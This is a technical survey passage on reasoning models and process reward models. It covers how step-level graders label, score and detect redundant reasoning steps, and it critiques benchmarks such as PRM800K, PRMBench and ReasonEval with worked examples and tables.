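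The broadest failure is inverse scaling, where a model becomes less accurate overall as it reasons more. Counting correct answers that became wrong can't establish this, because the extra reasoning may have corrected more answers than it made wrong. The 80 cases from *When More Thinking Hurts* are all correct answers that became wrong, so they show how the harm happens but not whether it outweighs the benefit. In the same paper, the best token budget on MATH-500 varied 7.5-fold with difficulty, so a single budget for all problems will be too small for some and unnecessarily large for others.

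In Kang and colleagues' data, only three of the 40 combinations show a net loss after the first answer. The largest loss, 2.1 points on AMC, is about seven traces out of 332, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer with or without reasoning, did about equally well both ways on S1-Bench. Hassid and colleagues found that the longest traces for a problem are less accurate, but this doesn't establish that longer reasoning lowers accuracy (inverse scaling) either, because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong.

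### Checks that change nothing

A check can be worth making even if it leaves the answer unchanged. In the earlier example, 80% of the model's first answers are right, and checking repairs 25% of the wrong answers and breaks 3% of the right ones. Out of 100 problems, about 78 answers stay right and 15 stay wrong, so nearly 93% of the checks make no difference to accuracy. Without checking, though, accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 80%. Only five checks in 100 repair an answer, and the model can't run just those five without a way to identify wrong answers beforehand.

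An answer that the check leaves unchanged is also slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one. In this example, 84% of unchanged answers are right, compared with 80% of all answers before the check. This helps a system that can decline to answer. The system in *REIN* gave no substantive answer in 262 cases, most of which began with a wrong or unreliable draft.

The benefit of checking shrinks with each repetition, since a second check that uses the same method will probably miss the same mistake. Chang and colleagues distinguish checks of intermediate steps, which the model makes while deriving the answer, from checks of a finished result. They object only to repeated checks of a finished result.

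Checks can also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one, even though they had seen only half as many problems. Nearly all of the gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and very little from correcting wrong ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

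## How do step-level graders score a redundant step when the final answer is right?

The pen solution in the first section reaches the right answer, 8, although up to four of its seven steps don't contribute to it. Outcome grading gives it full marks, but step-level graders treat redundant steps differently. Some accept them as correct, some report them in a separate score, some count them as errors, and some deduct points. Much of this disagreement comes from one dataset, PRM800K, and from how later researchers treated its middle label.

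### The neutral label

Lightman et al. (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems. Under the labelling instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

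Under these instructions, redundant steps can get different labels. In the pen solution, repeating 12/3 = 4 is clearly neutral. The remark that pens are often blue is correct, but a labeller could find it inappropriate in context and mark it negative. A labeller could also mark a redundant check negative if it involved a long calculation, because it would be hard to verify.

The main text of the paper instead describes the neutral label as a sign of ambiguity. Its examples are subtly misleading steps and poor suggestions that are still technically valid. A subtly misleading step is worse than a harmless repetition, but both get the same label. Lightman and colleagues wanted the label so that labellers could record their doubt and the researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative. They chose positive because it gave slightly better results in the comparison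 described below.

Their data collection also showed a risk of accepting neutral steps. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated several candidates for the next step of a solution. The solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". In the later phase, people labelled whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

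The labellers stopped at the first mistake, so redundant steps after it have no label. Lightman and colleagues also chose wrong solutions that their process reward model (PRM) had rated highly, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer. Most of the neutral steps in this training data probably come from solutions that later go wrong.

### Passing or failing a redundant step

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the three labels to questions in 14 subjects, from law to chemistry. The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged each step as GOOD, OK or BAD. An OK step is correct and easy to verify but adds little. The paper's examples are restating earlier information and encouragement such as "Good job!".

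The model outputs only the position of the first BAD step. Every step before it gets the label 1, the BAD step gets −1, and the researchers discard the steps after it. An OK step therefore gets the same label as a GOOD one, so the PRM is not trained to distinguish them.

Irrelevant steps, circular reasoning and steps that lead to dead ends are still BAD. In the pen solution, steps 1 to 3 would get the label 1, the remark about blue pens in step 4 would get −1, and steps 5 to 7, including the answer, would be dropped. The training data would then contain a correct solution marked as having a mistake in step 4. Repetition is also hard to classify as OK or BAD. Step 6 goes back to the calculation in step 2, which one reader might call restating and another circular.

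Zeng and colleagues added these definitions to make the labels more accurate and consistent. They had the model judge 30 solutions it had found free of mistakes a second time, without the definitions or the right answers. Its agreement with the researchers' judgments fell from 83% to 7%. Since they removed the definitions and the answers together, we can't tell how much the definitions helped.

*PRMBench*, a test for process reward models, treats every redundant step as an error to detect. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of fault. Of the 6,216 test cases, 758 contain unnecessary steps and another 758 contain circular reasoning, together 24% of the test.

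Song and colleagues say that redundant steps do not affect correctness, but include them as test cases because they use extra computation, make reasoning less efficient and obscure the core of the problem. These are good reasons to want a grader that notices redundancy. But a PRM that has learned only to judge whether each step is correct is right to accept a redundant step, and it loses marks for doing so. A low score on these cases shows that the PRM doesn't flag redundancy, but doesn't measure how well it recognises mistakes.

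Counting redundancy as an error also conflicts with the common rule of marking the first wrong step and every later step as incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) train models to follow this rule in *LeanPRM*. The rule makes sense for a real mistake, because later steps may build on it, but it would also mark every step after a harmless repetition as incorrect. *PRMBench*'s standard score counts only the faulty steps themselves as errors, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced it with a test of whether the model finds the first faulty step.

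Their own training labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in ordinary language and in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks the formal version. An unnecessary but valid step passes, because a formal checker like Lean tests whether a step follows, not whether the proof needs it. The step then counts as correct as long as no earlier step has failed.

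*ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 human-labeled solutions, also tests whether a grader can find the first error. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a missing justification counts as an error in it only if it affects the solution's validity. By that standard, a redundant step should pass too, since the solution is equally valid with or without it.

Tests that sort steps only into correct and erroneous can count a neutral step as either one or leave it out of the scoring. One such test is *VisualProcessBench*, which covers problems with images. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a cut-off to its PRM's score and compares the resulting yes-or-no judgement with the human label. Leaving neutral steps out is reasonable where people can't agree on the label, but it doesn't test how the grader handles redundancy.

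### A separate score for redundancy

Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval on PRM800K but kept the neutral label separate instead of merging it into one of the others. For each step, ReasonEval gives the probabilities that the step is positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. Two scores follow from them:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

A solution's validity score is the lowest validity score among its steps, so one probable mistake is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Its redundancy score is the highest among its steps. Being useless doesn't lower a correct step's validity score, so the step doesn't lower the solution's validity score either.

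Xia and colleagues tested whether p(neutral) belongs in the validity score. They used 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step, and measured how often the score ranks a correct step above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. All seven versions of ReasonEval did better with p(neutral) included. Including it raised the figure from 89.6% to 92.8% for the largest version and from 67.1% to 80.0% for the weakest.

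This is good evidence for accepting redundant steps when the aim is to find mistakes. Without p(neutral), a harmless restatement scores low like a mistake, so the score is worse at separating the two. The test also fits the question closely, because every solution in it had the right final answer.

The evidence for taking the lowest validity is weaker. Xia and colleagues report that the minimum beats averaging by a large margin, but their comparison seems to contain a copying error. For all seven versions, the figures given for the minimum match those for judging single steps, where there are no scores to combine. The figures for the arithmetic mean match those from a different test that left out p(neutral). Elsewhere the paper gives separate figures for whole solutions scored by the minimum. Using those figures, the minimum beats the geometric mean for six of the seven versions, but for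 the largest one the lead is only 90.8% to 90.3%.

For redundancy, averaging did slightly better than taking the maximum (64.2% versus 62.7% for the largest version). Xia and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces noise, because ReasonEval judges redundancy less accurately than validity. They kept the maximum anyway, partly because they expected better models to make the noise less of a problem.

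The redundancy score also differs slightly from its description. Xia and colleagues say it measures a step's usefulness given that the step is valid, but the score is p(neutral), which isn't conditional on validity. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being positive, 25% of being neutral and 70% of being negative. Its redundancy score is 0.25, but if the step is valid, the chance that it is useless is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. For steps that are almost certainly correct, the two numbers are nearly the same.

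### From step scores to one score

Choosing among several solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculate it by multiplying the step scores. They also tried using the lowest step score instead, and tested both rules with neutral steps counted as positive and as negative. For each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

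| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor, and a gap of four problems could easily be due to chance. For the rest of their work, they used the product of the step scores and counted neutral steps as positive. They noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

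The same choices greatly affect the score of a single solution. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps needed to solve the pen problem (steps 2, 3 and 7) probabilities of 0.95 for positive, 0.03 for neutral and 0.02 for negative. It gives the other four steps 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If neutral counts as positive, each needed step scores 0.98 and each of the others scores 0.95. If neutral counts as negative, the scores are 0.95 and 0.25.

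| Scoring rule | All seven steps | Only the three useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral as positive, product | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Neutral as positive, minimum | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Neutral as positive, mean | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Neutral as negative, product | 0.003 | 0.86 |
| Neutral as negative, minimum | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Neutral as negative, mean | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| ReasonEval's redundancy (maximum) | 0.70 | 0.03 |

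Even with neutral steps counted as positive, the product falls from 0.94 to 0.77. No step has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, but each of the four extra steps lowers the product a little. Part of this drop is spurious, because multiplying the scores counts a repeated step as a separate chance to go wrong. If 12/3 = 4 is right in step 2, it is also right when step 6 repeats it.

Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions more. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.90 for a solution of 10 steps and 0.37 for one of 100. Lightman and colleagues worked with fairly short solutions, so the bias they call slight could be serious for the long traces that reasoning models write.

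Multiplying step scores can therefore rank a wrong solution above a correct but redundant one. Suppose a rival solution has three steps that score 0.98, 0.98 and 0.81, and the last contains a mistake. Its product is 0.78, just above the pen solution's 0.77. Using the minimum step score ranks them correctly, with 0.95 for the pen solution and 0.81 for the rival. If neutral steps count as negative, even the minimum can fail. A three-step rival with a step that the PRM rates as 70% likely to be wrong could score 0.30, above the pen solution's 0.25.

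These choices made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, possibly because it counted only right answers. A rule change that replaces a redundant right solution with a concise right one leaves that count the same. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the PRM may often select a right one with few neutral steps. A developer who samples only a handful may have no such alternative, so the treatment of neutral steps could matter more, though the experiment doesn't test this.

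How the grader classifies a step can also matter more than the rule for combining scores. The example assumes that the PRM classifies the remark about blue pens as neutral. If the PRM instead classified it as inappropriate, with a 70% chance of being negative, the step's validity would be 0.30. The solution's minimum score would then fall from 0.95 to 0.30, even with neutral steps counted as positive. A PRM trained on Zeng and colleagues' labels might do this, since those labels class irrelevant steps as BAD.

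Zeng and colleagues compared the minimum, the mean, and the last step's score, and found that the minimum gave the largest gain overall. If only the last step counted, the pen solution would score 0.98, and redundant steps would affect the result only if they changed how the PRM scored that step.

They also choose an answer by weighted vote, in which each solution adds its score to the total for its answer and the highest total wins. Counting neutral steps as negative can reverse the result. Suppose two solutions like the pen solution give the right answer, and a concise solution with a minimum step score of 0.60 gives a wrong one. The right answer wins 1.90 to 0.60 if neutral steps count as positive, but loses 0.50 to 0.60 if they count as negative.

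### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate a step's value by having a model continue the solution several times from the end of that step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. If K of N continuations succeed, the estimated chance of success from that point is K/N. Li, Huang and colleagues use these labels, with 16 continuations for each point.

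A purely redundant step leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it passes under a rule that a step must not lower that chance and fails under a rule that a step must raise it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* follows a strict version of the second rule when it gives credit for raising the model's confidence.

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a rule of the first kind to train a PRM for a task in which a model must write a test that reveals a bug in a program. They sample eight continuations from each point and label a step positive if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the success rate before it.

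Gan and colleagues describe this as requiring sufficient progress, but a step that makes no progress has a ratio of 1 and passes. With only eight continuations, the threshold of 0.9 rejects any step that lowers the count of successes, even though it is below 1. Going from eight successes to seven gives a ratio of 0.875, and losing one success from a lower starting point gives an even lower ratio.

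Chance alone will often make the count of successful continuations fall after a redundant step, so many labels for these steps would be close to random. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% both before and after the step, and the researchers sample eight continuations at each point. The second count is lower than the first about 40% of the time, equal 20% of the time and higher 40% of the time. The step then fails the "no worse" rule in about 40% of cases and passes a "must improve" rule in about 40%.

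Gan and colleagues reduce this problem by having another language model judge whether each step is valid. They keep a solution only if the model's judgement matches the sampled label at every step. If an unlucky count gives a harmless step the wrong label, they will usually drop the solution, which keeps that label out of the training data. But solutions with more steps have more chances of an unlucky count, so this filter probably removes them more often.

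Requiring improvement also works poorly on easy problems. Any current model can answer the pen question from the start, so all eight continuations would succeed at every point. No step could improve on that, so even the needed steps, 12/3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8, would fail a "must improve" rule. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a step is redundant.

Some PRMs use the chance of success itself as the step's score, without the comparison. The standard PRM that Li, Huang and colleagues use as a baseline does this, and ranks solutions by their average step score. Averaging can reward redundant steps near the end. Suppose the chance of success is 0.60 after the first useful step, 0.80 after the second and 0.98 after the third, which gives the answer. The average is 0.79. If the solution then adds four more steps that repeat earlier work and the chance stays at 0.98, the average rises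 to 0.90. The product of the scores would fall slightly, from 0.47 to 0.43, and the minimum would stay at 0.60.

### Deducting points

A human grader can give credit for the right answer and still deduct points for repetitive reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had three annotators grade solutions to 150 mathematical puzzles this way. Each puzzle has a reference list of 2 to 10 necessary steps, and a solution earns up to 7 points for covering them and 3 points for the right answer. The annotators can then deduct up to 1 point for verbose, repetitive or circular reasoning, up to 1 for an early mistake and up to 1 for a lack of rigour.

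Redundancy lowers the score, but by less than missing an essential step does. If the reference has five steps, a solution loses 1.4 points for missing one and at most 1 point for repetition. A complete solution with the right answer gets at least 9 out of 10 if redundancy is its only fault. Zheng and colleagues consider the ability to build structured, minimal and coherent arguments part of reasoning competence, which gives them a reason to penalise redundancy even when it causes no mistakes.

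Their automatic score is much harsher. It doesn't look for redundancy directly but compares the number of steps N with the reference number L. With r = |N − L|/L, the deduction is

4r × e^r, up to a maximum of 3 points out of 10.

If the reference has five steps, a solution loses about 1 point for one extra step, 2.4 for two, and the full 3 for three or more. If the reference for the pen problem consists of its three useful steps, the seven-step solution loses 3 points. A solution that divides the same useful work into smaller steps would lose just as many. Solutions that are too short also lose points, at a higher rate.

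This penalty is hard to reconcile with another principle in the paper. Zheng and colleagues say that the reference steps don't prescribe how a model should write, and that a trace may be longer and include self-checking. But a trace with a few separate checks can lose nearly a third of its marks. In their combined score, the step-based part counts for 70%, which limits the loss for extra steps to 2.1 points, still twice what a human annotator could deduct.

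The automatic penalties did bring scores closer to human judgement. Adding the penalties for step count and for early mistakes raised the correlation with the annotators' scores from 0.604 to 0.633 for the trained PRM, and from 0.637 to 0.642 for Gemini-3-Pro, the language model used as a judge.

This isn't independent support for penalising length. The annotators' rubric already contained deductions for redundancy and early mistakes, so scores that include similar deductions should agree with it better. Zheng and colleagues also chose the size of the penalties to maximise agreement with people on separate validation data. They added both penalties at once, so the gain may come entirely from the penalty for early mistakes.

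### Which treatment suits which purpose?

A grader that judges correctness should count redundant steps as correct, as Xia and colleagues' test suggests. Otherwise, it would report a mistake in many sound solutions. In the same paper, a false positive is a right answer whose solution has a validity below 0.25. If neutral steps counted as negative, the pen solution would have a validity of exactly 0.25, although nothing in it is wrong.

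A separate redundancy score is more useful for measuring token use, but its maximum over all steps is a poor summary because a solution with one redundant step and a solution with forty can both score 0.70. Adding up p(neutral) over all steps gives the expected number of redundant steps, which is 4 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.03 = 2.9 for the pen solution. Weighting each step by its number of tokens would give an estimate of wasted text. A developer can count a solution's total tokens without a grader, but the redundancy score helps identify which tokens the model could have left out.

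Ranking candidates is the most difficult case. The same-problem comparisons in the second section suggest that right solutions tend to contain less review and fewer abandoned attempts, so a small deduction for redundancy might help to pick them. However, Lightman and colleagues' results show no sign of a benefit, and a large deduction lets a concise wrong solution outrank a redundant right one. It would be safer to rank solutions by validity and use redundancy only to break near-ties. This would save the reader some text with little risk to the answer.

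When ranking unfinished solutions, however, the grader needs to reward progress in some way, because accepting redundant steps can keep a solution from ever ending. If the grader only predicts correctness, restating the problem is very safe and might score 0.98, while a difficult but useful step scores 0.85. A search that keeps the highest-scoring step would choose the restatement, and could do so again at the next step. This is a practical problem. Lightman and colleagues' early data collection produced endless neutral steps, even though their procedure used a neutral step only when it had no positive one.

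Deducting points for a redundant step makes more sense in teaching, because the grader is partly judging the quality of the explanation. Xia and colleagues worry that redundant steps could mislead school students. But what counts as redundant should depend on what the student needs. Restating the problem or repeating an earlier result may help a beginner follow the solution, even if a model could do without it.

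A single total also doesn't show why a solution lost points. Under Zheng and colleagues' rubric, a complete solution that loses a point for repetition gets 9 out of 10, the same as one that loses a point for skipping part of a proof, although the two students or models need opposite advice. Reporting the deductions separately would solve this.

The rubric's deduction for a lack of rigour is a useful counterweight because it discourages solvers from leaving out a check that the argument needs. In one puzzle, the solver has to combine six numbers to reach 6 while scoring as many points as possible for the operations used. The last step in the reference list is to verify that the expression is correct and that its score is the maximum, so the annotators would give credit for this check even when it only confirms the answer.

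## How reliably can graders recognise redundant steps?

Reporting redundancy separately, or using it to break near-ties, works only if the grader can identify redundant steps. Researchers test this by giving the grader solutions whose redundant steps they already know and counting how often it finds them.

Studies mostly report two measures, AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that the grader gives a randomly chosen redundant step a higher redundancy score than a randomly chosen step that isn't redundant, so guessing gets 50%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged steps that are redundant and recall R is the share of redundant steps that the grader flags. If a grader flags four steps, three of them correctly, and misses three other redundant steps, P is 75%, R is 50% and F1 is 60%.

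### Redundancy is harder to spot than mistakes

In 2024, Xia and colleagues tested how well ReasonEval finds redundant steps, using 150 solutions with redundant steps and 150 without, all from the PRM800K test set. They compared this with how well it finds wrong steps. The table shows step-level AUC for three of the seven versions of ReasonEval, each trained from a different base model, and for Math-Shepherd, a PRM whose training labels only mark steps as correct or incorrect.

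| Grader | Redundant steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, from WizardMath-7B (newer version) | 72.2% | 89.5% |
| ReasonEval, from Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| ReasonEval, from Llemma-34B | 67.3% | 92.8% |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 53.0% | 77.2% |

The best result for redundant steps was 72.2%, compared with 92.8% for wrong steps. The solutions and labels in the redundancy test came from the same dataset as ReasonEval's training data, while the wrong steps came from other models' solutions. An unfamiliar style of writing therefore can't explain the lower result for redundant steps.

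Base models that were better at mathematics generally made better detectors of wrong steps, but not of redundant ones. The version of ReasonEval trained from Llemma-34B was the best of the seven at finding wrong steps and the worst at finding redundant ones. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because developers have trained the base models to be correct rather than efficient. Another likely reason is that ReasonEval scores each step from the text up to that point, which is enough to check a calculation but doesn't show whether a later step will use the result.

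ReasonEval was even worse at telling which whole solutions contained a redundant step, with an AUC of 65.6% at best.

### Steps inserted on purpose

For the redundancy cases in *PRMBench*, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o modify correct solutions. Where a solution went from A to B, GPT-4o either inserted unnecessary steps in between or made the reasoning loop back to A before continuing to B. The solutions with unnecessary steps average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 count as redundant.

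A grader's score on the test is in practice the average of two F1 values, one for finding the faulty steps and one for recognising the good ones. People scored 80.2 on the redundancy cases, while the 14 open PRMs averaged 50.5. Flipping a coin for each step would score about 42 and accepting every step about 46.5, because on average only 2.0 of 15.3 steps are redundant.

The table shows five graders on these cases. The last column is calculated from their F1 and recall.

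| Grader | Redundant steps flagged | Good steps flagged | Score | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 2.6% | 50.4 | 76% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% | 61.0 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 33.5% | 57.0 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller sample) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 63.0 | 69% |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 47.1% | 9.1% | 68.5 | 56% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepts almost every redundant step, as we would expect from a PRM that judges only correctness. It isn't a poor grader in general, since it scores 73.9 on cases with unsound steps.

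ReasonEval-7B, which has a separate redundancy score, did best of the open PRMs on the original test. The 34-billion-parameter version again did worse, with 54.8. ReasonEval-7B did even better on a second version of the test covering physics, chemistry and biology, scoring between 69.4 and 74.5 on redundancy, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 42.8 and 44.8. ReasonEval's training data was all mathematics, so what it learned about redundancy seems to carry over to other subjects.

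A PRM can do badly on *PRMBench* and still be good at choosing correct answers. Song and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem in two sets of competition mathematics problems. Math-Shepherd, which scored 47.0 overall on *PRMBench*, chose a correct answer 74.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5, did so 73.4% of the time.

### False flags in correct solutions

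For each of the five graders in the table, most flags were false. This can happen even when a grader flags few of the good steps, because there are many more good steps than redundant ones. Gemini-2.0-thinking flags nearly half of the redundant steps and only 9% of the good ones. But solutions average 2.0 redundant steps and 13.3 good ones, so it produces about 0.9 correct flags and 1.2 false ones per solution.

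False flags are a serious problem for anyone who wants to mark down correct solutions for redundancy. If a correct solution has 13 steps, all useful, and the grader has an independent 9.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 71% chance that it flags at least one. Deducting a point for any flagged step would therefore penalise most concise solutions of this length. With GPT-4o's false-flag rate of 33.5%, it would penalise almost all of them.

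A developer could require a higher redundancy score before flagging a step, but the grader would then miss more redundant steps. Counting flags instead of reacting to the first one would also help. At Gemini-2.0-thinking's rates, a solution with 13 useful steps gets 1.2 flags on average, and adding ten redundant steps raises this to 5.9. The count therefore separates concise solutions from very redundant ones much better than the flags identify individual redundant steps. But it can't reliably separate a concise solution from one with a single redundant step, because that step adds only about half a flag on average.

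GPT-4o inserted the steps that count as redundant, and the test treats all other steps as good. But the original solutions can also contain redundant steps, so some of the steps behind these false flags may in fact be redundant.

### Graders from 2026

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, prompted four small language models to grade solutions from *PRMBench*, 200 with redundant or circular steps and 200 with unsound steps. The last column covers only the solutions with redundant or circular steps.

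| Model | Redundant or circular steps found | Unsound steps found | Good steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54% | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 72% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 65% | 72% | 27% |

All four found fewer redundant or circular steps than unsound ones. Their F1 for redundant and circular steps was 38% to 47%, while the older Gemini-2.0-thinking had about 46% on each kind. These results show no clear progress, but all four are cheap models, and the largest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

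Giving graders the right answer made little difference. Ling and colleagues compared grading with and without the answer for the four models on three groups of errors. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, a very small gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on redundant and circular steps. With that many comparisons at the usual 5% level, one such result could easily be chance. Even when given the final answer, a grader still has to work out which steps contributed to it.

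Another approach is to train a PRM on labels that measure each step's effect on the answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use a language model's own probabilities for this. If p is the model's probability for an answer, the step's reward is

ln(p with the step / p without it) for the right answer, minus the average of the same quantity over several wrong answers.

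Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 80% and lowers that of the only wrong answer considered from 20% to 5%. Its reward is ln(1.6) − ln(0.25) ≈ 1.86. A step that changes neither probability gets 0. The method needs no sampled continuations and cut the time needed to label data by 84%.

Lee and colleagues expect their method to penalise redundant steps, but the resulting PRM barely detects them. Even the best version, which also uses sampled continuations for each solution's first step, scored 51.3 on the redundancy cases of *PRMBench*. A PRM trained only on labels from sampled continuations scored 37.6, and ReasonEval-7B scored 61.0. Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the test itself, which favours their method.

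The formula may explain the low score. As written, it compares the question plus one step with the question alone, leaving out the earlier steps. In the pen example, step 6 repeats 12/3 = 4 and would get about the same reward as step 2, which first calculates it. The formula could detect that the remark about blue pens is useless, but not that a step is a repetition. Including the earlier steps in both probabilities would fix this.

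### How good are the labels?

All these scores are calculated as if the labels were right. If people disagree about which steps are redundant, even a perfect grader can't score 100%. For example, if 20% of the steps labelled redundant were useful and 20% of those labelled useful were redundant, a grader that classified every step correctly would have an AUC of 80%. ReasonEval's 72.2% would then be fairly close to the maximum. The rate of wrong labels is unknown, but the neutral label that Xia and colleagues use to mark redundancy also covers steps that Lightman and colleagues describe as ambiguous.

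*PRMBench* should avoid some of this problem because GPT-4o was told which kind of step to insert. Five volunteers checked 10% of the test and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. But their instructions were to accept a change only if the new reasoning was "exactly wrong" and the error was of the right type. A redundant step is correct by definition and can't meet the first condition, so the volunteers must have interpreted the instruction in their own way.

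The human score of 80.2 also rests on little data. Three volunteers each graded three of the nine categories, with 50 solutions per category, so the redundancy score apparently comes from one person. Still, that person agreed with the labels much more often than any model did, so the inserted steps can't be hopelessly ambiguous.

One of the paper's own examples shows how difficult the labelling can be. The problem is to compute

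(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

After reducing the expression to a product of squared sines, the altered solution uses the formula for a sum of two sines, which doesn't help. It states the formula, substitutes the two angles and simplifies the fractions. These three steps are true, and the first mistake comes after them. Song and colleagues label the whole detour as false statements, although its first half is better described as redundant.

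The same solution begins by calling the expression x, and two steps later writes out the entire expression again. That later step fits the paper's own definition of redundancy, since removing it wouldn't affect the solution. But it counts as good because it was in the original solution, so a grader that flagged it would lose marks.

The inserted steps may also differ from those that models write on their own. GPT-4o added them to solutions from an older model, so a grader might notice a change of style rather than the redundancy. The inserted steps also serve no purpose, whereas a model's own re-checks and alternative methods usually do. Artificial redundancy could therefore be easier to spot. Xia and colleagues' results ease this concern, because they used redundant steps that a model had written naturally and also found redundancy much harder to detect than mistakes.

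Agreement on natural redundancy seems to be only moderate, as Nie and colleagues found when three language models labelled the same traces.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, report what looks like better agreement. They study models that answer questions by searching for documents. They had QwQ-32B label each step good or bad, and told it to mark a step bad if it added no information, for example if it restated the question or repeated earlier reasoning. They then labelled 50 solutions themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps.

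However, QwQ-32B marked 64% of all steps good, and two graders who each marked steps good at random at that rate would agree 54% of the time. We can also learn almost nothing from the 84% about steps that contain only reasoning, because these make up 0.5% of the data. Fifty solutions contain about 170 steps, so we would expect only one of this kind. QwQ-32B marked 74% of such steps bad across the whole dataset, but the check can't show whether people would agree.

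### Following the dependencies

A grader can draw a graph of which steps depend on which, as Li and colleagues do in *CoTJudger*, instead of judging steps one at a time. This can catch an entire abandoned method, even if each of its steps looks like progress when read in order. It also catches repetitions, such as step 6 in the pen example.

The disadvantage is that one mistake in the graph can affect many steps. If the grader misses the arrow from step 2 to step 3, it wrongly marks both step 2 and the restatement it depends on as redundant. A solution with ten necessary steps in a row has nine arrows, so a grader that finds each arrow 98% of the time recovers the complete chain only 83% of the time.

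Ling and colleagues tested how accurately models can graph the dependencies between reasoning steps. They took 500 logic problems whose official proofs list what each step depends on, wrote each proof as a numbered trace, and had three models from the GPT-5.4 family find the dependencies. For most problems, all three models found exactly the right dependencies, and their average F1 scores differed by about 1%.

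This is good evidence that current models can follow dependencies in tidy proofs. It doesn't show that they can do so in traces full of false starts and repeated checks, where it is often unclear which of two identical results a later step uses. Li and colleagues report stable step counts for GPT-5, but that doesn't show that its arrows are right either.

Ling and colleagues also compare several traces of the same problem. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write five traces and removes steps whose words differ unusually from the words the traces share. It then combines the remaining steps into one graph and writes a new solution from it. The word filter is likely to remove an irrelevant remark that appears in only one trace. But a verbatim repetition contains the same words as the original step, so the filter has to keep both or remove both. If it keeps both, they merge later, when CRAFT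 combines identical steps in the graph. CRAFT would probably keep a needless check that appears in all five traces, and it could remove a useful idea that appears in only one.

CRAFT raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, from 33.7% to 55.5% and cut the average solution from 40 steps to 7. These results don't show that comparing traces finds the redundant steps, because CRAFT still reached 48.8% in a separate test where it had only one trace and so nothing to compare. Most of the gain must come from other parts of the method, such as rewriting the solution step by step.

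### Long traces

The solutions in *PRMBench* have about 13 steps on average, but the reasoning models that Zhai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 wrote up to 62. A flag is likely to be more trustworthy in a longer trace, because a larger share of the steps is likely to be redundant. Suppose that 40 of 60 steps are redundant and that Gemini-2.0-thinking's rates stay the same. It would flag about 19 of the redundant steps, miss the other 21, and wrongly flag about 2 useful steps. Only about one flag in ten would be false, compared with more than half in *PRMBench*.

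The rates may well get worse, though, because the grader has to connect a repeated step with one that may be 50 steps earlier, and may have to read just as far ahead to recognise that a method is abandoned. A PRM that scores each step from the preceding text can recognise repetitions but not methods that are abandoned later, however well it is trained.

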